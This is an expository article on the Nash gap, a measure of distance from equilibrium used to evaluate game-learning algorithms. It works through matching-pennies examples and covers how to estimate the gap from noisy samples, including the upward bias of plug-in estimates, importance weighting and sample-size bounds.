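# The Nash Gap: Measuring How Far Learning Algorithms Are from Equilibrium, and Estimating It from Samples

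## What the Nash gap measures

The Nash gap measures how far the players of a game are from a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. It is the sum, over all players, of how much more each could earn by switching to their best available strategy while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. People who build algorithms that learn to play games use it to judge the result, and some algorithms compute it while running to pick the best of the strategies they have produced.

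### Games and equilibria

A game here consists of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a table giving each player's payoff for every joint action, meaning one action per player. In matching pennies, which is about the smallest interesting case, two players each show a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, the row player wins 1 and the column player loses 1; if they differ, the column player wins 1 and the row player loses 1. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

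Players may randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. A joint strategy consists of one mixed strategy per player. The players draw their actions independently, and each evaluates a joint strategy by its expected payoff, which is the average of the table's entries weighted by the probability of each joint action.

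A player's best response is a strategy that earns them the most if the other players keep their strategies fixed, and there may be several. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) said that one joint strategy "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. His equilibrium point, now called the Nash equilibrium, is a joint strategy that counters itself. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players show heads with probability one half, because an opponent could exploit any bias towards heads or tails.

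Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. He assumed that players act independently, without coalitions or communication, and the Nash gap relies on the same assumption.

Algorithms that work by successive approximation rarely reach an exact equilibrium. The goal is instead an epsilon-equilibrium, a joint strategy in which no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by deviating alone.

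### From deviation gains to the gap

Write s for a joint strategy, uᵢ(s) for player i's expected payoff under it, and s₋ᵢ for what everyone except player i is doing. Player i's deviation gain is the best-response payoff minus the present one:

gᵢ(s) = max over r of uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)

where r ranges over all of player i's strategies. The Nash gap is g₁(s) + g₂(s) + … + gₙ(s).

No deviation gain can be negative, since a player can always keep the present strategy and gain nothing. The sum is therefore zero only if every term is zero, which means that every player is already at a best response. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. By the existence theorem, every finite game has such an equilibrium, so the gap's minimum is known in advance to be zero, whereas the minimum of many other quantities that people minimise is not known.

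The maximum in the formula can be found by checking only the pure strategies, even though there are infinitely many mixed ones. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Nash states this as a step toward his theorem. For a player with ten actions, the best-response payoff is therefore the largest of ten expected payoffs.

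Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6 and the column player shows heads with probability 0.7, so x = (0.6, 0.4) and y = (0.7, 0.3).

- The row player's heads earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and tails earns −0.4. The present mix earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.08. Pure heads would earn 0.4, so the deviation gain is 0.32.
- The column player's heads earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and tails earns 0.2. The present mix earns −0.08. Pure tails would earn 0.2, so the deviation gain is 0.28.

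The Nash gap is 0.60. The two deviation gains that make it up can also be calculated from how often each player chooses the worse action. The row player shows tails 40% of the time, and tails earns 0.8 less than heads on average, so the row player's gain is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The column player shows heads 70% of the time, and heads earns 0.4 less than tails, so the column player's gain is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. In general, a player's deviation gain is the probability of each inferior action times how much less it earns than the best action, summed over the actions. At an equilibrium these gains are zero, so players mix only between actions that are tied for best.

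All of this assumes that the payoff table is known. A learner that observes only noisy payoffs has to estimate the gap, which is difficult.

### Zero-sum games and the duality gap

In a two-player zero-sum game, the formula simplifies. Let A be the matrix of payoffs to the row player, so that under strategies x and y the row player expects xᵀAy and the column player expects −xᵀAy. Let α(y) be the most the row player could expect against y, and β(x) the row player's expected payoff from x when the column player best-responds. The row player's deviation gain is α(y) − xᵀAy, and the column player's is xᵀAy − β(x). The current payoff cancels in their sum, leaving α(y) − β(x).

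Optimisation theorists call this difference the duality gap, and *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (Do, Aldridge and Nguyen, 2026) uses the two names interchangeably. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every such game has a value, the payoff that the row player gets at any equilibrium. This value always lies between β(x) and α(y), so the gap is the width of an interval that contains it, and we can compute the gap without knowing the value. In the matching pennies example, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 and contains the game's value, 0.

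The value also gives a second way to split the gap between the players. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) measures how far each player's worst case falls short of the value. In the example, the shortfall is 0.2 for the row player and 0.4 for the column player. These also add up to 0.60, but the split differs from the deviation gains of 0.32 and 0.28. The column player has the larger shortfall because its strategy is further from an even mix and therefore worse. The row player has the larger deviation gain because there is more to win from the column player's mistake than from the row player's. A large deviation gain therefore doesn't mean that the player who has it is the one playing badly.

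### Origin and names

The Nash gap is much older than the learning algorithms it is now used to evaluate. The gains it measures already appear in Nash's 1951 existence proof, which shifts probability towards every action that would beat the player's present payoff and shows that the shifting stops only at an equilibrium. The sum over players comes from Nikaidô and Isoda (1955), in *Note on non-cooperative convex game*. Their function takes two joint strategies and adds up what each player would gain by moving from the first to the second while all the others stay at the first. The Nash gap is the maximum of this function over the second joint strategy. Kim and Kum (2005), in *Existence of Nash equilibria with C-convexity*, follow the same method in an existence proof. They sum the payoffs that players get from switching one at a time, show that a joint strategy is an equilibrium if no switch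 raises the sum, and then use a fixed-point theorem to prove that there is such a strategy.

Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, turn the maximised function into something to minimise. The gap adds up what each player could gain by switching alone, and they warn against reading it as the improvement in total payoff if all players switched to their best responses at once. In the matching pennies example, the gap is 0.60. If both players switch together, the row player to heads and the column player to tails, the coins never match and the row player goes from earning 0.08 to losing 1, but the total payoff remains zero.

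Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the name NashConv in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, where they used it for the sum of deviation gains when testing learning agents on Leduc poker, a six-card benchmark. They noted that people call this sum exploitability in two-player games, but papers define exploitability differently. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the word for the full sum, while *Student of Games* (2021) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) use it for half the sum. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use the mean over players, which is also half the sum when there are two players. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash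 Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, define it as the largest single deviation gain.

| Quantity | Formula | Names in use | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of gains | g₁ + … + gₙ | Nash gap, NashConv, duality gap (zero-sum), exploitability | 0.60 |
| Largest gain | max gᵢ | exploitability; the smallest epsilon for an epsilon-equilibrium | 0.32 |
| Mean gain | (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n | exploitability; half the sum when n = 2 | 0.30 |

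Papers could therefore report an exploitability of 0.60, 0.32 or 0.30 for the same pair of strategies. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which aimed to reproduce published results on small poker games, had to account for original papers that reported NashConv, exploitability, or either one in thousandths of a blind per hand.

Conversion between the mean and the sum is exact: multiply or divide by the number of players. For the largest gain there are only bounds. It is at least the mean and at most the sum, so

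largest gain ≤ Nash gap ≤ n × largest gain.

The left side holds with equality when only one player can gain, and the right side when all players can gain equally. With two players, the gap is therefore at most twice the largest individual gain. Do and colleagues use this to treat the gap as a certificate, since a gap of at most epsilon guarantees an epsilon-equilibrium. The converse guarantee weakens as players are added, because an epsilon-equilibrium with n players can have a gap as large as n times epsilon. Ten players who could each gain 0.05 have a gap of 0.5, as do ten players of whom one could gain 0.5 and the rest nothing.

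The definition of epsilon also varies. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* requires the sum to be at most epsilon, which is stricter than the usual condition. *Approximate exploitability* limits the largest shortfall from the value, so epsilon in the example would be 0.4 instead of 0.32.

### Why reward and stillness are poor substitutes

A learner observes its own reward without extra work, but that reward does not show how far play is from equilibrium. In the example, the row player earns 0.08 per round, more than its equilibrium payoff of 0, yet it could earn 0.32 more by changing its strategy. If the row player instead always shows heads while the column player mixes evenly, both earn their equilibrium payoff of 0, but the gap is 1 because the column player could switch to tails and win every round.

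Lanctot and colleagues found that, in a simple game of laser tag, the reward a pair of agents earned in training was a bad guide to what each would earn with a partner from another run. They trained pairs with different random seeds, then mixed agents from different runs. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together averaged a return of 30.44 and mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, the average fell from 20.15 to 5.71. In an apple-gathering game, where coordination presumably matters little, there was almost no loss. The experiment did not measure the Nash gap, and by itself it does not show that the pairs had failed to reach an equilibrium, since different pairs may have reached different equilibria.

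Lanctot and colleagues also compared their methods in poker with neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method in which agents learn to respond to their opponents' average past play. Neural fictitious self-play ended with a lower NashConv, but the newer methods won more against a fixed set of opponents. Which is better depends on what the agent is for. The gap measures how well an agent plays against an opponent who finds every weakness, and an agent can be good at punishing weak players while having weaknesses of its own.

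Stillness is no better as evidence. Consider the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning in which the probability xₖ of action k changes at the rate

xₖ × [(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy]

so that actions grow if they earn more than the player's current average. An action with probability zero stays at zero however good it is. If a player puts all the probability on one action, that action's payoff is the average, the bracket is zero, and again nothing moves. Every pure joint strategy is therefore a resting point. One of them is heads against heads in matching pennies, where the column player loses every round, could gain 2 by switching, and never switches. Lanctot and colleagues deal with this by forcing every probability to stay above a small floor.

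The same thing can happen when a learner adjusts parameters that produce the probabilities indirectly. Do and colleagues represent mixed strategies with quantum circuits and adjust the circuits' angles. They prove that the method approaches points where the payoff's slope with respect to the angles is nearly zero, but such a point need not be an equilibrium, so they report the Nash gap of the resulting strategies. For example, if a single quantum bit gives heads with probability cos²(θ/2), then at θ = 0 the player always shows heads and the slope of that probability is zero. A gradient method started there would not move, whatever the opponent did. Minimising the gap directly does not remove the problem. Marrinan and colleagues guarantee only that their method reaches a stationary point of a smoothed version of the gap, which is an equilibrium under an additional condition on the game.

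A learning algorithm can keep changing its joint strategy indefinitely while staying at equilibrium. In one of Nash's examples, each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so every joint strategy is an equilibrium and has a gap of zero. In other games, a learner can reach a joint strategy with a small gap and then move to one with a larger gap, so the last iterate (the joint strategy the algorithm holds when it stops) may not have the smallest gap of those it visited.

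### What the gap leaves out

Strategies can have a small gap and still be far from every equilibrium. Suppose each of two players has one action that gives a payoff of 1 and another that gives 0.99, whatever the opponent does. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the action with payoff 1. If both always choose the other action, the gap is only 0.02, although their strategies are as far from the equilibrium as possible. Strategies close enough to an equilibrium do have a small gap, because expected payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities. The gap is therefore useful for judging how much money is at stake, but a small gap is not enough to predict which actions the players will choose.

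The gap is measured in the same units as the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 makes the gap 100 times larger without changing anyone's behaviour, so a gap of 0.05 can be small in one game and large in another. Gemp and colleagues largely avoid this problem by putting all payoffs between 0 and 1. The sum also adds one player's units to another's, which is a subtler problem. If only the column player's payoffs in the example were ten times larger, the equilibrium would stay the same, but that player's deviation gain would be 2.8 and the gap would be 3.12. The column player would then account for nine tenths of the gap instead of less than half. Reporting a sum or a mean therefore assumes that different players' payoffs are comparable. Nash equilibrium itself doesn't require this assumption, and Nash, discussing cooperative games, called it "unnecessarily restrictive".

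The gap also doesn't measure what players could gain by switching actions together. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they both choose their first actions and 0 otherwise. If both choose their second actions, neither can gain by switching alone, so the gap is zero, even though each would gain 1 if they switched together. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) extends Nikaidô and Isoda's function from unilateral to "k-lateral" deviations, but learning researchers use the unilateral gap.

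That game also has an equilibrium in which both players get 1, and its gap is zero too. The gap doesn't distinguish between equilibria. This is harmless in two-player zero-sum games, because all equilibria give the same payoffs, as Nash noted in 1950, and because they are interchangeable, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. *Student of Games* covers only such games, partly for this reason. In other games, it can matter a great deal which equilibrium the players reach. Take a game that pays both players 1 if they make the same choice and −10 if they do not. It has three equilibria: both players choose the first action, both choose the second, or both toss a fair coin, which earns each of them −4.5 on average. All three have a gap of zero. Two pairs of learners could each settle on a different pure equilibrium,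 and every player would then lose 10 if the pairs swapped partners. Something like this may explain the losses in laser tag. Gemp and colleagues suggest adding a further requirement to the search, such as a minimum total payoff, which leaves the user to decide what makes one equilibrium better than another.

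## Matching pennies with noisy payoffs: estimating the gap from sampled joint actions

The matching pennies example used a known payoff table to calculate the gap of 0.60. Now an analyst knows both strategies but not the table, and must estimate the gap by watching the game. In each round, the row player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the column player shows heads with probability 0.7. The analyst sees both coins and one noisy payoff, which is the row player's true payoff of 1 or −1 plus a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The column player gets the negative of this noisy payoff, so the game remains zero-sum. In *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) call this bandit feedback, meaning that each round gives a noisy reading of only the table entry selected by the players' actions. The error is typically about as large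 as the stake, so a single round gives very little information about that entry.

### The plug-in estimate

The plug-in estimate puts sample averages where the formula for the gap has true expected payoffs. After 100 rounds, the analyst does the following:

1. For each of a player's actions, average the payoffs that the player got in the rounds with that action.
2. Average the player's payoffs over all 100 rounds, which estimates the present payoff.
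3. Take the largest average from step 1, which estimates the best-response payoff.
4. Subtract the present payoff to get the player's estimated deviation gain.
5. Repeat for the other player and add the two gains.

Here is an invented sample, in which each joint action happens to come up exactly as often as expected.

| Row, column | Rounds | True payoff to row | Average observed payoff to row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
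| heads, heads | 42 | 1 | 1.10 |
| heads, tails | 18 | −1 | −0.80 |
| tails, heads | 28 | −1 | −1.15 |
| tails, tails | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |

The row player's payoff averages 0.53 over the 60 rounds of heads and −0.58 over the 40 rounds of tails. The average over all rounds is 0.086, so the estimated gain is 0.53 − 0.086 = 0.444. The column player averages −0.20 with heads, 0.18 with tails and −0.086 overall, so its estimated gain is 0.266. The estimated gap is 0.71, compared with a true gap of 0.60.

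When the row player chooses heads, the column player's coin makes the payoff 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. This has variance 0.84, and the noise adds 1 to the variance. With about 60 samples, the standard error of the average payoff (its typical distance from the true mean) is √(1.84/60), or about 0.175. The same calculation gives 0.21 for the row player's tails, and 0.17 and 0.26 for the column player's heads and tails. The standard error of the whole gap is a little over 0.2, so an estimate of 0.71 is not unusual.

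An analyst who knows the strategies can get a more precise estimate from the same sample. The 0.84 in the variance comes from chance variation in how often the column player shows heads, but the true frequency is known to be 0.7. The analyst can therefore average the heads–heads and heads–tails rounds separately, then combine the two averages with weights 0.7 and 0.3. This removes the 0.84 and cuts the standard error from 0.175 to 0.13. The method works while the table is small, but with 100 actions per player there are 10,000 joint actions, and most of them would never appear in a sample of this size.

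### Why the estimate is too high near an equilibrium

If both players now toss fair coins, they are at the exact equilibrium and the true gap is 0. Each action comes up about 50 times in 100 rounds. The payoff has variance 2, half from the opponent's coin and half from the noise, so each action's average has a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2. Both actions have an expected payoff of 0, but their averages will almost never be equal, and step 3 takes the larger. The larger of two independent normal errors is on average 0.56 standard errors above zero, which here is 0.11. The overall average from step 2 is unbiased, so it doesn't cancel this upward bias. The plug-in estimate therefore averages about 0.11 for each player and 0.23 for the gap.

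The estimated gain equals the share of rounds in which the player chose the action with the lower average payoff, times the difference between the two averages. It therefore cannot be negative, and errors in either direction push it up from zero.

The bias for each player is about 1.13/√n after n rounds, which is 0.056 at 400 rounds and 0.011 at 10,000.

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the largest sample average overestimates the best action's expected payoff on average, unless the best action is certain to have the largest sample average. This is because the best action's own sample average is unbiased, and the largest sample average is never below it and sometimes above it. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. A blog discussion, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), compares it to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder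 has very likely underestimated the cost of the job.

The overestimate is largest when the actions' true values are tied. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces faulty simulation results from the original paper, and the corrected numbers still show the overestimate shrinking as the true values move apart. The same thing happens in matching pennies. At the strategies with a gap of 0.60, the row player's two actions differ in value by 0.8 and the bias in that player's gain is below 0.001. The column player's actions differ by only 0.4 and the bias is about 0.014. This is a problem for judging a learning algorithm by its estimated gap, because all the actions a player mixes between at an equilibrium are tied, so the bias is largest where the algorithm is supposed to end up. Subtracting a standard correction doesn't work, because the right correction depends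 on how far apart the true values are, which the analyst doesn't know.

The bias also grows with the number of actions. In the next table, a player has k equally good actions, with payoffs of variance 2 as before.

| Tied actions | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Bias with 50 samples per action | Bias with 1,000 samples in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
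| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of actions if the number of samples per action is fixed. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* likewise gives an overestimate of about two standard deviations for 30 options. If the total number of samples is fixed instead, the overestimate grows much faster, because each action also gets fewer samples. A player with 100 actions and 1,000 samples would appear to have a deviation gain of about 1.12 when the true gain is 0.

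Van Hasselt simulated the same situation with 100,000 visitors and up to 1,000 web ads, all with a true click rate of 50%. With 1,000 ads, each had 100 visitors, and the highest observed click rate overestimated the true one by more than 15 percentage points. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since the standard error is 5 points and the expected maximum of 1,000 errors is about 3.2 standard errors. All of the excess comes from selection, because the ads have the same true click rate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) quantifies this effect for running totals with equal means by splitting the expected maximum into a "selection premium" for each new observation.

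In general, no reasonable estimator can avoid the bias altogether. The maximum of several means has a kink wherever two of them tie for largest, but the expected value of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly with the means, so the two cannot agree everywhere. Van Hasselt cites proofs of this for normal distributions and several other families. Gemp and colleagues list the maximum as the obstacle to estimating the gap without bias, and they minimise a different quantity without a maximum.

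*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends a Bayesian correction that pulls noisy averages towards a prior over the true values. How well this works depends on the prior. Van Hasselt tries it on two fair coins, each tossed twice, with a prior that treats every chance of heads as equally likely. The Bayesian estimate of the higher chance of heads averages 0.658, though the true value is 0.5. He gives the average of the plug-in estimate as 21/32, or 0.656, and concludes that the Bayesian estimate is slightly worse. That figure seems to be a slip, because the plug-in estimate averages 11/16, or about 0.69, over the 16 equally likely outcomes. The Bayesian estimate is therefore a bit better, but it keeps most of the bias.

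### Three ways to collect the samples

So far the players have generated the data by playing their own strategies. This uses samples efficiently, because every round contributes to the estimates for both players. But an action is sampled only as often as its player chooses it. If the row player showed heads with probability 0.01 instead of 0.6, 100 rounds would contain one round of heads on average and none 37% of the time. Individual entries of the table are observed even less often. As Maiti and colleagues note, the number of observations of a joint action grows with the product of the two players' probabilities, so an opponent can hide part of the table by never playing certain actions.

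Importance weighting uses data from one set of strategies to evaluate another. It multiplies each observed payoff by a weight, the probability of the joint action under the strategies being evaluated divided by its probability under the strategies that produced the data. To estimate the row player's payoff from always playing heads, the analyst weights each of the original 100 rounds by 1/0.6 if the row player chose heads and by 0 if tails, then averages the weighted payoffs over all 100 rounds. The row player chooses heads with probability 0.6 and each heads round counts 1/0.6 times, so the estimate is right on average.

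Weighting increases the variance. If p is the probability of heads and u its true expected payoff, the variance of the weighted average after n rounds is (2/p − u²)/n, where 2 is the average squared payoff. With n = 100 and p = 0.6, the standard error is 0.178, slightly more than the simple average's 0.175. At p = 0.01 it is 1.41, because a single noisy payoff counts a hundred times.

The weighted average's variance also depends on the level of the payoffs. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the game and the simple average's standard error unchanged, but raises the weighted average's standard error at p = 0.6 from 0.18 to 0.87. The simple average divides by the actual number of heads rounds, whereas the weighted average in effect divides by the expected number, and the difference between these counts matters more when payoffs are large.

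*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2020) uses importance weighting to estimate the gap from logged play. In a Markov game, the players' actions also determine which state, and therefore which payoff table, comes next. The paper compares importance weighting with a "doubly robust" method, which starts from the predictions of a fitted payoff model and applies the weights only to the model's errors. A decent model captures the payoff level, so the estimate is no longer sensitive to it.

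The estimators were tested on rock-paper-scissors, with logs from players who followed a near-optimal strategy 70% of the time and otherwise always chose rock (player 1) or paper (player 2). With 250 logged games, the root-mean-square error was 0.085 for plain importance weighting and 0.0036 for the doubly robust method. With 1,000 games, the errors were 0.044 and practically zero. The doubly robust errors are probably so small because the payoffs in ordinary rock-paper-scissors are not noisy, so a model can learn a joint action's payoff exactly from one observation. In a two-round version, where the first result determines the second round's payoffs, the errors with 1,000 games were 15.5 for plain weighting and 4.33 for the doubly robust method. Weights multiply from one round to the next, and the variance of plain importance weighting generally grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

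Weighting makes the estimated value of each deviation correct on average, but the largest of several such estimates is still too high on average. Abe and Kaneko split their log, fitting the model on some games and using others to correct its errors. But they pick the best deviation using the same combined estimates that they then report, so this upward bias remains.

With a simulator, the analyst can query each deviation directly. To value the row player's heads, the analyst fixes heads, draws the column player's action from the column player's strategy, and queries the simulator for a payoff. The analyst can choose how many samples to take for each action, regardless of how often the player uses it. The row player's present payoff can be computed without further queries, as 0.6 times the average for heads plus 0.4 times the average for tails.

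The following standard errors for the value of heads to the row player assume 100 rounds or queries in total. Direct queries must cover all four deviations, so each deviation gets 25.

| Method | Heads has probability 0.6 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own play, simple average | 0.18 | about 1.4, if heads occurs at all | no estimate |
| Own play, importance weighting | 0.18 | 1.4 | no estimate |
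| Direct queries | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Sampling the players' own play is more efficient than querying actions directly when strategies mix fairly evenly, but direct queries are better once some action is rare. In larger games, most strategies use many actions rarely or never.

Gemp and colleagues describe two versions of direct querying for a player with m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. In the first, the analyst draws the other players' actions once and tries all m actions against them, which takes m queries. In the second, the analyst tries a single action, chosen uniformly at random, and multiplies its payoff by m, which takes one query but gives values anywhere between 0 and m. Averaging m repetitions of the second version does not make up for this wider range. If ten actions all have a payoff of 0.9, the first version finds all ten values exactly with ten queries. After ten queries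 of the second version, the estimate for each action still has a standard deviation of 0.85.

The analyst also has to average over the opponent's actions before taking the maximum. Taking the maximum separately for each sampled coin assumes each player knows the opponent's coin and so always wins 1. The estimated gap at the equilibrium of matching pennies would then be 2, even without noise, and more samples would not reduce it.

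### Actions that nobody plays

An unplayed action is a worse problem than a rare one because it makes the estimate too low, and no amount of data helps. Suppose both players always show heads. Each player then has an average payoff only for heads, and that average equals the player's current payoff, so the plug-in estimate is exactly 0 however many rounds are sampled. The true gap is 2, which is the column player's gain from switching to tails.

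Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that one missing entry is enough. They compare two games that differ only in the payoff when the row player chooses a₂ and the column player chooses b₁. The entries are payoffs to the row player.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The log covers the other three joint actions evenly. The only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2. The gap of (a₁, b₁) is 0 in game 1, but it is 0.75 in game 2, where the row player could switch to a₂ and get 1 instead of 0.25. The log looks the same in both games, even though it contains plenty of data on (a₁, b₁). Cui and Du prove that any joint strategy an algorithm picks from such a log has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

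The data therefore have to cover the joint strategy and every way one player could deviate from it, but not joint actions in which both players deviate. Cui and Du prove that coverage of one-player deviations from an equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for learning an equilibrium from a log. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that this condition is circular, since checking it requires knowing the equilibrium to be learned. That is a fair objection for learning, but not for measuring the gap of a given joint strategy, because the analyst then knows which deviations matter and can check whether the log contains them. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) builds on this to choose a payoff model from logs, assessing the candidate models on one-player replacements as well as on the joint strategies the players would actually use.

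Filling in the missing entries may require the players to play badly for a while. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a game with three actions per player in which the joint action (3, 3) has a gap of 2ε, where ε is small and unknown. Playing (3, 3) shows only that its payoff is 0. To find ε, the players have to try (2, 3) or (3, 2), each of which has a gap of 1 + ε. A gambler choosing between slot machines doesn't have this problem, because playing a machine is also how you find out how good it is. Trying the worse joint actions in a simulator only takes more queries, but it costs money when the players' payoffs are real while they learn.

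### How many samples are enough

Standard errors describe typical mistakes. A guarantee needs a bound on the probability of a large one. Suppose that all observed payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with a win in matching pennies paying 1 and a loss paying 0. This halves the scale, so the gap of 0.60 becomes 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of N independent payoffs in this range misses its true mean by more than t with probability at most

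2 × exp(−2Nt²).

Six averages go into the gap: the values of heads and tails for each player, and each player's present payoff. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. All six averages are therefore within t of the truth with probability at least 95% if 12 × exp(−2Nt²) ≤ 0.05, which means

N ≥ ln(240) / (2t²).

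The best-response payoff and the present payoff can each be off by t, so a deviation gain can be off by 2t. Keeping the error in each player's gain to at most 0.1 requires t = 0.05, which takes about N = 1,100 samples for each of the six averages, or 6,600 in total. The gap is the sum of the two gains, so its error is then at most 0.2, which is large compared with the true gap of 0.30. Halving that error takes four times as many samples.

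In a zero-sum or constant-sum game, the analyst can avoid most of this sampling because the players' current payoffs add up to a known constant and don't need to be estimated. Only four averages remain to be estimated, and about 1,000 samples for each are enough to estimate the whole gap to within 0.1.

The number of samples needed per average grows only logarithmically with the number of averages. With 100 actions for each of two players, there are 202 averages instead of six, and each needs about 1,800 samples instead of 1,100. The total rises to more than 360,000, mostly because there are more averages to estimate. Adaptive methods, which stop sampling a deviation once it is clearly inferior, can reduce the total.

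Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded payoffs, so it doesn't cover the normal noise in the earlier examples. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) note that similar inequalities exist for many kinds of unbounded noise. They also note that the union bound, unlike a slightly tighter formula in earlier work, remains valid when payoffs are correlated, for example because the weather in a simulation affects everyone.

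### Errors in the whole table

These calculations apply to one joint strategy, which the analyst fixed before sampling. An analyst who wants to measure many joint strategies, or who uses the data to choose one, needs a guarantee that covers all of them, and can get it by estimating every entry of the payoff table.

In a zero-sum game, an error of at most τ in every payoff matrix entry changes the gap of any joint strategy (x, y) by at most 2τ. The gap is α(y) − β(x), where α(y) is the row player's best payoff against y and β(x) is the lowest payoff the row player can get by playing x. Each row's expected payoff against y is a weighted average of entries, so it changes by at most τ, and so does the largest of these payoffs, α(y). The same reasoning applies to β(x), so the gap changes by at most 2τ.

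The bound cannot be improved. In matching pennies, if the row player always shows tails and the column player always shows heads, the gap is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the estimate of the row player's payoff is too high by τ at heads–heads and too low by τ at tails–heads, the estimated gap is 2 + 2τ.

In games that are not zero-sum, the players' current payoffs don't cancel, so each player's deviation gain can be off by 2τ and, with n players, the gap can be off by 2nτ. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) states the one-player bound by calling regret, its name for the deviation gain, a "2-Lipschitz" property of the payoffs, and shows that the bound carries over from pure to mixed strategies. An exact equilibrium of the estimated table is therefore a 2τ-equilibrium of the true game, a result that also appears in *A Generalised Method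 for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018). Areyan Viqueria and colleagues add the converse, that every true equilibrium is a 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated table, so an analyst who lists all the table's 2τ-equilibria misses no true equilibrium. Every profile on that list is also a 4τ-equilibrium of the true game.

Estimating the whole table takes many samples in large games. For two players with 100 actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.05, each of the 10,000 entries requires about 2,600 samples, or 26 million in total. In a zero-sum game, directly querying the 200 one-player deviations from a single joint strategy would take about 360,000 samples for the same accuracy. Estimating the table takes fewer samples only if the analyst evaluates more than about 70 joint strategies.

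Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also try a bound based on Rademacher averages, which measure how closely the sampled payoffs can match random signs. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of payoffs being estimated, and it can be tighter when those payoffs are correlated. But they calculate that, at 90% confidence, it can beat the Hoeffding bound only in games with at least 50 million payoffs to estimate.

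### Choosing on one half and valuing on the other

The plug-in estimate is too high because the same errors that make a deviation look best also inflate its estimated value. Sample splitting avoids this by using the first 50 rounds to choose each player's best-looking action and the other 50 to estimate how much the player would gain by switching to it. The errors in the second half are independent of the choice, so the estimate of that action's gain is unbiased. But the chosen action may not be the best one, so sample splitting underestimates the deviation gain on average unless the first half is certain to find a best action. Van Hasselt proves this and notes that this downward bias vanishes when all actions are tied, which is the plug-in estimate's worst case.

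With 100 rounds of matching pennies, the two methods give the following average estimates of the gap, on the original payoff scale.

| Strategies | True gap | Plug-in estimate | Sample splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads with probability 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Both toss fair coins | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

Away from equilibrium, splitting does worse. Most of its error comes from the column player, who shows tails only about 15 times in the first half, so heads has an 18% chance of looking better. Each such mistake lowers the value of the chosen action by 0.4. Van Hasselt found the same pattern in a second advertising simulation, where click rates ranged from 2% to 5%. Taking the highest observed rate was the most accurate method with 30 ads but the least accurate with 3,000, whose rates are much closer together.

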